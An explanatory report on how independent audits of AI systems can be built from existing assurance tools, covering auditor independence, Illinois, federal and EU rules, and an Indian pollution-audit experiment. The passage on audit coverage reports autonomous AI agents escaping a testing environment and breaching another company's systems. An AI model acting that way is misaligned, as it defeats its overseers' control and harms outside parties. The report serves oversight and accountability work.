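# Building Independent Audits of AI Systems from Existing Assurance Tools

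## What an independent AI audit is and which existing tools it uses

An independent AI audit is a systematic examination, by people outside the company, of whether an AI system or the company that runs it meets stated requirements. The auditors gather evidence, compare it with the requirements and report their conclusion to people who could not have done the checking themselves. Investors rely on outside accountants in much this way, and shoppers rely on food inspectors. Such checking is less common for AI, but there is a growing stock of material that auditors could use, including risk assessments, test scores, published descriptions of models, operating logs and management certificates. Companies mostly produce these for their own purposes, and it is an open question whether outsiders can assemble them into an audit that people should trust.

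Osterby, a fictional company used here as an example, sells software that ranks job applicants. The software sends each application to a general-purpose language model, which another company developed and Osterby pays to use. The model scores the application, and the employer's recruiter sees a list with the highest scores at the top. The software handles 120,000 applications a year, so a fault that affects one in a hundred would affect 1,200 applications, and few of the applicants would ever learn of it. Osterby writes the instructions that go to the model but cannot see how the supplier trained it.

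### Assurance, evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming" and "evaluation" interchangeably, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group. As a result, an employer that asks Osterby for "an audit" may receive a test score from Osterby's own engineers, and both may think the request has been met.

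Assurance is justified confidence, given to someone who cannot check for themselves, that a claim about a system or organisation is true. The term comes from accountancy, as the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes, and the accountants' definition specifies whose confidence counts. In the Australian APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), a practitioner seeks enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that will raise the confidence of intended users "other than the responsible party". *Three party relationship*, a guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes the same three roles of responsible party, users and practitioner. Osterby is the responsible party, and the users include employers and applicants. Testing that satisfies only Osterby's management gives no assurance in this sense,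 however good the testing is.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models and distinguishes two activities in auditing, evaluation and verification. Evaluation means measuring or analysing properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as the share of women among the applicants Osterby's tool puts in its top ten. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as Osterby's statement that it tested the current version before release.

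An audit uses both, and adds criteria and a conclusion. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the parts. Criteria are the requirements an auditor judges against, whether they come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policy. Evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion, and the auditor reaches the conclusion after considering all the findings together. Suppose Osterby's contracts promise that it strips applicants' names before anything reaches the model. That promise is the criterion. The auditor takes 500 logged requests as evidence and sees names in eleven of them, which is a finding of nonconformity. How much it affects the conclusion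 depends on the other findings.

Without criteria, the same work yields a measurement and perhaps some suggestions. As the UK government's guide puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, uses a definition in which the aim of an audit is accountability, meaning that somebody has to answer for the result. It holds that an audit does not end with a thorough performance analysis.

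Who does the examining matters as much as what they do. ISO distinguishes three kinds of audit by the auditor's position:

- In a first-party or internal audit, Osterby's own staff, or people acting for them, examine Osterby.
- In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in Osterby does so; a supermarket chain that uses the tool might send its own specialists.
- In a third-party audit, an independent auditing organisation or a public authority does the work.

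Strictly, a third party is neither the auditee (the company under audit) nor its customer, and has no stake in the result. But in a common scheme that Bogen describes, a "second party" is a reviewer under contract to the auditee. A consultancy that Osterby hires would be a second party in that scheme, but could present itself as a third party under ISO's scheme.

### The proposal: assessments, audit trails and adherence

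*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) makes the central case for building AI audits from practices that other industries already use. Its twenty authors included NASA engineers, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. The paper focuses mainly on life-critical systems in transport, healthcare and finance, but its definition of safety includes emotional and financial harm as well as physical harm. The proposed audit is based on three "AAA" principles: prospective risk Assessments, operational Audit trails and Adherence to the requirements of each jurisdiction.

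The developer does the assessment before anyone uses the system, listing the ways it could cause harm, ranking each by probability and severity, and choosing countermeasures, including how closely a human should supervise. Falco and colleagues want the list to cover everyone the system might affect, since developers can overlook harms to people unlike themselves. They also want the assessment updated as the system continues to learn, because assumptions that were true at launch can stop being true.

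The audit trail is a record, kept during operation, that lets an outsider reconstruct what a system and its operators did. It is based on the flight data recorder, which shows investigators what an aircraft was doing, and in what circumstances, when it crashed or nearly crashed. What the trail records should depend on the industry. A medical device should record every keypress with a time stamp, while a trading system that already logs each trade may need to log more about how the software reached its decision. For Osterby, a useful trail would hold the application, the exact instructions sent to the model, the model's version, the score, and what the recruiter did next. Even with such a record, investigators must still take testimony, collect other evidence and interpret it all. In 2021 there was no standard recorder for AI systems and no agreed procedure for investigating their accidents.

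Adherence means that the system complies with the rules of the place and sector it works in. In the paper's example, a care robot is subject to both a city's privacy rules and healthcare regulations. The paper proposes a national oversight board for each industry to rule on doubtful cases that audits uncover. It acknowledges that this means more regulators but argues that the gain in agility justifies them.

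By 2021 many organisations had published principles for AI, and the paper explains why it does not simply propose enforcing them. It cites a survey of 84 sets of ethical principles, in which transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60. Despite this agreement, the principles give little help to an engineer deciding what to build or an inspector deciding what to look for. Enforcement would also cost too much, since no single body could police every developer.

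The proposed alternative divides the work into three parts. An open process with many participants turns laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that an auditor can mark as met or not met. Independent auditors check compliance with these rules and can examine trade secrets without publishing them. Institutions that already have power over companies then press them to comply. Insurers can require an audit before they sell cover, courts can treat audits as part of a company's duty of care, and government agencies can fine a company or shut it down.

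One candidate rule for "fairness" at Osterby is the 80% ratio, which Bogen says US tests of hiring discrimination generally use. An auditor divides one group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group, and the tool fails if the result is below 0.8. If 20% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants reach the shortlist, the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails. If the female rate is 17%, the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes. Two auditors working separately on the same data would agree, which makes such a rule enforceable. But the rule does not settle whether 0.8 is the right threshold or the shortlist is the right place to measure, and Bogen warns that such thresholds may not be meaningful and can create artificial confidence. The whole proposal therefore depends on how well the rules are written.

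The 2021 paper's main precedent is financial auditing. It recounts that when the US adopted Generally Accepted Accounting Principles in 1973, the securities regulator made listed companies follow them in less than 18 months, and that people now trust audited accounts except in cases of malfeasance and fraud, such as Enron's. The paper gives that exception too little attention, since many readers of an audit report think it rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job auditors actually do. The 2021 paper argues by analogy and reports no trial of its own, and it acknowledges that the framework needs testing on working AI systems.

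### The tools that already exist

Several of the tools an independent AI audit needs already existed when Falco and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite risk-assessment standards for machinery and robots, and documentation formats such as Google's Model Cards and IBM's FactSheets. Others have appeared since, including ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable international standard for managing AI within an organisation. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing a scheme to accredit the firms that issue certificates against the standard.

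Each tool has a limited scope. The most familiar is risk assessment. *AI assurance* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that identifying and assessing risks does not by itself ensure that anyone avoids them. The other tools have similar gaps.

| Tool | What it is | What it can show | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system cards | A developer's description of a model, or of the whole system around it, with its properties and risks | What the developer claims to have built, tested and found | Whether the claims are true, and whether the developer softened or withheld bad results, a gap Brundage and colleagues see in public information generally |
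| Risk assessments | A ranked list of possible harms with planned countermeasures | Which dangers the company foresaw and what it meant to do | Whether anyone carried out the plan; harms that nobody imagined |
| Logs | Records of what the system and its operators did | What happened in a given case, and how often it happened | Anything the company chose not to record; often, the reason for an outcome |
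| Benchmarks | Fixed tests that give a score | How versions or rival systems compare on the same tasks | Behaviour in real use; whether the model met the test questions in training, a problem Bogen raises |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm | That a particular failure is possible | How common the failure is, unless the testers designed the exercise to measure that; failures they did not find |
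| Management-system certificates | A certifier's statement that a company's policies and processes meet a standard | That the company has an organised way of managing AI | Whether a particular product is accurate, fair or safe |
| Safety cases | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | How the company gets from its evidence to its claim of safety, and what it assumes on the way | Whether the evidence is sound and whether the argument omits an inconvenient danger |

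Formal verification would leave less unproven. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes it as using mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement. Falco and colleagues consider it valuable for checking specific features that engineers understand well. For highly automated systems, they add, it is usually impossible to define the full range of situations to be covered, so assessors need other methods, such as stress tests.

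The UK government's guide says there will be no "silver bullet" and advises companies to combine techniques. Combining them lets an auditor use one tool to check another. Suppose Osterby's risk assessment identifies a risk that the model marks down applicants with career gaps, and lists an instruction to ignore gaps as the fix. No single document in Osterby's files would show both whether the instruction was sent with every application and whether it worked. The auditor can check the first in the logs and the second by testing the model on pairs of applications that are identical except for the gap.

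### The case against: a collection of tools is not an audit

Sceptics can accept every row of the table and still deny that the rows together make an audit. Their best recent support is *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of whole AI systems rather than single components. It set three conditions for a genuine audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and attention to system-level risks. The documents easily met the third condition, because the review had selected them for their system-level focus, but they did not meet the other two. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor would be. Many gathered their evidence with existing evaluation tools such as risk assessments, and the review concluded that they resembled evaluations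 more than formal audits. More than 66% were concepts or proposals, so the finding describes a young research field better than the work of commercial auditors, but it still matches what sceptics predict when people start from the tools.

One objection is that auditors may depend on the company they audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors by their distance from the auditee. The lowest grade is a team reviewing its own work, followed by another team under the same managers, then an outside firm paid by the auditee, and finally an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays and that can enforce its rights of access. The paper reports that most third-party audits of algorithms today are in the third grade, where the auditee pays. This gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Falco and colleagues themselves acknowledged the danger in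 2021, noting that AI auditors faced damage to their reputations but no legal liability for misstating a system's safety.

Outside auditors have already examined hiring software. The auditing firm ORCAA examined the video-interview assessments of HireVue, a company in Osterby's line of business. HireVue required people to accept a legal agreement before they could read the report. According to Bogen, the report did not disclose how much influence the company may have had over its wording. When academics audited a similar company, pymetrics, they published the contract, the protocol and the budget. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered any results, and the company could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

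One objection is that auditors may lack the necessary skills. Auditing Osterby takes some knowledge of machine learning, employment law and technical standards, and few people have all three. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that British assurance firms struggle to hire staff with the full range of skills, and that it remains unclear which skills the job requires. Certificates of competence exist, but UKAS had not accredited any of the organisations that issued them. The roadmap also cites research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. In US aircraft certification, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a named quality-management standard, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*.

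The coverage objection is that even honest and able auditors may miss what matters. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) recounts that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A narrow audit can also do harm by lending credibility to an inadequate system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* calls "audit washing". The paper cites research on how audits under New York City's law on hiring algorithms might comply with it while assessing bias incompletely.

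Osterby faces the coverage problem because its auditor could test the ranking software thoroughly, read every log and interview every engineer, and still know nothing about how the supplier trained the model that produces the scores. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Osterby cannot arrange that second audit by itself.

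## Finding out what the audit must satisfy

A legislature can make Osterby's supplier submit to an audit, which Osterby cannot do itself. By December 2026, one US state had passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire one before the new year. A bill in Congress would go further than either. The European Union has the most detailed law, but it leaves companies to check their own systems for most of the uses it lists as high-risk.

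Anyone who commissions or carries out an audit has to start from these texts, because the criteria come from them, or ought to.

### Illinois: a company audited against its own promises

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already required these developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but neither state's law requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley points out.

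The audit duty falls on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each one must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it handles catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

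The Act audits compliance, and safety only indirectly. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, the part of the Act that deals with frameworks and disclosures. Some of those duties are plain enough for an auditor to mark as met or not met:

- Does the framework describe the company's approach to all ten subjects that the Act lists, among them risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its own models?
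- Has the company reviewed the framework within the past year, and published a justification within 30 days of any material change?
- Did every new or substantially modified model have a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, by the time of release?
- Has the company sent the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule?

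Section 10 also obliges the company to follow its framework, so every promise in that document becomes a criterion too. Suppose Osterby's supplier promises in its framework to test, before each release, how well the model answers expert questions about making pathogens, and to hold back any model that gets more than 60% right. If the auditor finds that the supplier ran the test on an earlier version than the one it released, the report must describe that deviation. If the supplier tested the right version and it scored 55%, the supplier complied. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 60% was a sensible threshold, since the company must describe its thresholds but may choose them.

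One clause in Section 10 comes closer to addressing safety itself. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If the supplier announced that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen while its own test results showed the opposite, an auditor could report a substantive breach. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Cooley goes further and lists the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation among the things AI audits must verify. The statute does not explicitly require this, and an auditor who wanted to report on it would have to find a basis in the company's framework.

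Some important duties fall outside the audit. Section 15 requires the company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and Section 20 protects whistleblowers. An auditor whose mandate is Section 10 will see the incident response described in the company's framework and whether the company followed it, but has no separate instruction to check that the reports reached the state.

A company that faces a penalty for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one. A commitment such as "We assess biological risks using appropriate methods" is very hard to violate. The law discourages this a little by requiring the company to publish its framework and publicly justify material changes, but the company can still lawfully lower its thresholds and then pass an audit against the lower ones. An audit report should therefore identify which version of the framework applied on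 each date, and readers should compare that version with the previous one.

The Illinois Act leaves a second gap in how the auditor should work. It requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules they follow when they audit financial statements. Those rules offer useful guidance on planning, evidence and documentation, but none on how many release decisions to sample or how to tell whether a safety test was any good. Illinois auditors therefore have criteria, which the audited companies write themselves, but no agreed method for judging against them.

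Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not take effect until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, but the company must publish within 30 days of receiving it.

### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

Three other state measures from 2026 concern auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) reports that all three became law. The Coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the California measures, so it has an interest in their success, but enactment is a matter of public record.

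California's SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to establish standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers against set requirements. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 only directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study IVO licensing and recommend legislation, which the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027.

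As the Coalition describes them, none of the three obliges a developer to undergo an audit. Virginia's HB 797 creates no audit, and in California the criteria depend on working groups. AB 1405 could still matter outside California. Several frontier developers have their headquarters in the state, and a firm that visits one of them for an Illinois audit would be wise to check whether it must register first.

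### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

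The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

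Under those deadlines, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor may therefore have nothing to audit against when appointed, and the company will write the standards itself. Critics quoted by the Associated Press objected to the accord's vague language on the day it came out, and the December deadlines do not make it clearer.

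The accord sets a more ambitious test than the Illinois Act. The Illinois test is whether the company did what it said, while the accord's is whether a control *works*. An auditor can judge that only once somebody has stated what the control is for. For example, suppose a filter is meant to block requests for help with cyberattacks. If the standard is that the filter must stop 99% of a fixed set of attempts, an auditor can run the set and report the percentage blocked. If the standard is that the company must maintain a filter, the auditor can report that there is one. With no standard, an honest auditor can describe what the company does but should refuse to give an opinion on whether it is adequate. The accord calls for an audit but supplies no criteria, so the auditor's first task in January will be to get them written down.

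### The FRONTIER Act: a judgement on whether the safeguards are adequate

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, would create two different examinations. It is a proposal, so companies have no obligations under it.

The federal bill's lower tier resembles the Illinois Act, often word for word. A developer with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months would have to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. The revenue threshold is much lower than in Illinois, so the bill could cover a young company that spends heavily but sells too little for the state law to apply. The bill also addresses two weaknesses in the Illinois Act. An Under Secretary of Commerce would issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, which limits how little a framework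 can contain. The auditor would also have a right of access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", where the Illinois Act mentions only materials, and so could ask an engineer why a safety test stopped early as well as read the test's log.

The upper tier applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are *adequate*. Of the American measures, only this one would require the judgment most people expect from a "safety audit". In the pathogen example, the IVO would have to say whether 60% is an acceptable threshold.

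The bill does supply a criterion for adequacy. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. One way to read this is as a comparison of expected values:

probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose an assessor expects a model to yield $20 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible incident would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that incident is one in a thousand, since the expected loss is $5 billion, but fails if the chance is one in a hundred, since the expected loss is then $50 billion. Nobody has a dependable way to tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same files. Center for Democracy and Technology's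 *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about which risks are key.

The drafters seem to have anticipated this. Each IVO would propose its own detailed criteria by submitting its benchmarks, metrics and methods to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary, advised by panels of experts, could license the IVO only after finding every element of its plan adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to report weaknesses, and perhaps to pad their reports with minor ones for protection.

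### The European Union: mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by use. For uses it classes as high-risk, it requires a "conformity assessment" before the system goes on the market, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail of these requirements.

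The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including employment, education and access to essential services, the provider does the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality-management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the AI system conforms. Osterby would follow this procedure if it sold its software in the EU. No outsider has to check any of this before the first sale, although national authorities can investigate afterwards.

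The eighth area is biometrics, which covers systems that identify or categorise people by their bodies. A provider that has fully applied the official harmonised standards may still choose self-assessment. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has not applied them in full, it must use a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a national authority. AI inside products that already have EU safety rules follows the procedure for that product. For example, software that reads medical scans needs a notified body whenever medical-device law requires one. The notified body reviews the quality system and the technical documentation, decides whether the system meets the legal requirements, and can refuse the certificate.

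General-purpose models, such as the one Osterby rents, come under separate rules. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", can show that they comply. Signatories agree to have the model tested by qualified independent external evaluators as well as by their own staff. A developer can skip the external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception reflects how few evaluators there are, but it also means that a developer can go without one because of the shortage.

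The code calls for evaluation in the sense used here, but not for an audit. An external evaluator can report whether a model helped with a dangerous task in testing, but does not have to judge whether the company followed the code. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, subject to the European Commission's supervision.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The dates for high-risk systems are less settled. Under the 2024 text, those rules apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for products. Anyone planning an assessment should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act.

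### The rules side by side

| | Illinois Act | White House accord | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Frontier developers above two levels of revenue and AI spending | Providers of AI for listed uses or in regulated products | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
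| **What is examined** | Compliance with Section 10, including the company's own framework | Whether internal controls work | Compliance with the company's framework; for the largest, also adequacy of safeguards | Conformity with the Act's requirements | The model's dangerous capabilities and behaviour |
| **Who may do it** | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An "independent external auditor" | The same as Illinois; for the largest, also a licensed IVO | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometrics and products | Qualified independent evaluators, beside the developer's own |
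| **Access owed** | Materials reasonably necessary; the company may restrict notes and copies | None stated in the dated pledges | Materials, records, personnel and systems | For a notified body: documents and data, and the model itself as a last resort | Enough to carry out the evaluation |
| **What is published** | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Nothing promised in the dated pledges | The same as Illinois; IVO reports go to the government and the developer | A public database entry for most listed uses, without an assessment report | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risk |
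| **On failure** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per further violation | No legal penalty | For the compliance tier, up to $1 million per violation per day; an IVO can lose its licence | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms | None under the code; fines for breaching the Act itself |
| **Start** | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date to finish | One year after enactment; for IVO assessments, one year after the first suitable licence | 2 August 2026 in the 2024 text, with postponement proposed | 2 August 2025 for the duties the code supports |
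| **What the examiner can conclude** | The company did or did not substantially do what the law and its framework require | Nothing firm until the company sets standards | The same as Illinois; for the largest, that safeguards are or are not adequate | The system does or does not meet the legal requirements | The model did or did not show a given danger under test |

In Illinois, a company can be liable for fines if it skips the audit or breaks its framework, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. A bad report carries no fine of its own. But Cooley warns developers that a report may become a roadmap for regulators, since it describes the gaps between policy and practice, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege in the audit. This is sound advice for a client, and it means auditors can expect lawyers to be involved.

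Officials who might use the report may not see all of it. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state a right to only the redacted version, while the company keeps the full one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would receive an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes in redacted form.

A developer may not need separate state and federal audits. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, provided it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passed it. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is a promise among its signatories and imposes no requirements.

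None of these American measures covers Osterby, which has never trained a frontier model. New York City's law on hiring algorithms applies to employers that use such tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. Osterby's supplier is due for its first Illinois audit in 2028, but that audit will concern catastrophic risk. The report could be thorough and find no problems without covering whether the model marks down applicants with career gaps. An employer that wants an outsider to answer that question will have to require it by contract and include the criteria in the contract.

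## Appointing and paying the auditor

An employer that puts an audit clause in its contract with Osterby has to decide who will choose the auditor. If the clause leaves this open, Osterby will pick a firm, pay its fee and decide a year later whether to hire it again. Most third-party audits of algorithms work this way. The arrangement is quick to set up, and a company that picked its own auditor has little excuse for refusing to cooperate. But the auditor has a financial reason to find nothing wrong.

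### How an auditor comes to favour its client

Osterby could get a favourable audit without anyone lying. Suppose it asks five firms what they would charge and how they would test the software for sex discrimination. Four would compare the rates at which men and women reach the shortlist, where Osterby's ratio is 0.75 and fails the 80% test. The fifth would compare the rates at which they reach a longer list of "possible" candidates, where the ratio is 0.85. Osterby hires the fifth firm, which does careful work and reports a pass. This is auditor shopping, and readers of the report cannot detect it because the other four firms never publish anything.

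A company that shops for an auditor can also exploit ordinary mistakes. Suppose the software has a serious fault that each competent firm has a 20% chance of missing. If Osterby can collect private preliminary opinions from five firms before it signs with one, and the firms err independently, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Even after being appointed, an auditor has an incentive to keep the client for next year's fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that shows the effect of this incentive. Both agencies rated the same companies, but one was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

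The auditor may also sell the client something else, or buy from it. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, one that works inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An Accenture evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in Claude has found it in a product that Accenture depends on, and readers would have to trust that this dependence did not affect the findings.

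Evaluators of frontier models also depend on the developer for access. A group whose standing comes from testing unreleased models can lose that standing if the developer withdraws access, even if its funding doesn't change. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists future access among the pressures that the evaluators' own independence standard does not address. This pressure matters more to some groups than to others. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". Many assessors are in a weaker position. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes them as relatively small, and so vulnerable to direct financial dependence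 on the companies they evaluate.

An auditor can give way to these pressures without noticing. Some psychologists and economists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If this were the only cause of bias, changing who pays the auditor would do little good. Duflo and her co-authors tested whether it would help.

### The experiment in Gujarat

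Gujarat, a state in western India, has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most fifteen factories a year. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

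Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. At most plants, that was less than the cost of taking the measurements and having a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers. The regulator didn't believe the reports, thought them useless for enforcement, and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to try something else. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the experiment changed four things:

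- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency "back-checked" a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not when one would come.
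- From the start of the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how accurate the back-checks showed its readings to be.

Late in the second year, the same agencies made unannounced back-checks at a random sample of the plants under the old system. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a drop of about 80%, and they reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher.

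About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties, since the regulator reserved its harshest ones for plants far above the limit.

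Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two systems. The same firms that skewed their reports in favor of plants that paid them reported more truthfully when the plant could neither choose them nor withhold the fee, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though the researchers did find some non-experimental evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped on its own. Gujarat's old system already had recertification, a limit on consecutive years and a threat of decertification, yet its rate of false passes was 29%. Those three safeguards may therefore not be enough for AI auditors either.

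### What carries over to AI

Duflo and her co-authors warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. For frontier AI, the obvious difficulty is the small number of companies. If the six signatories of the White House accord each had one audit a year, and an inspector repeated one audit in five at random, there would be an average of 1.2 repeats a year, shared among several audit firms. A lenient firm could go for years without having an audit repeated. The back-checks in Gujarat covered enough readings to expose a consistent bias, but with only six audits a year, it would be hard to tell a generous report from an honest difference of opinion.

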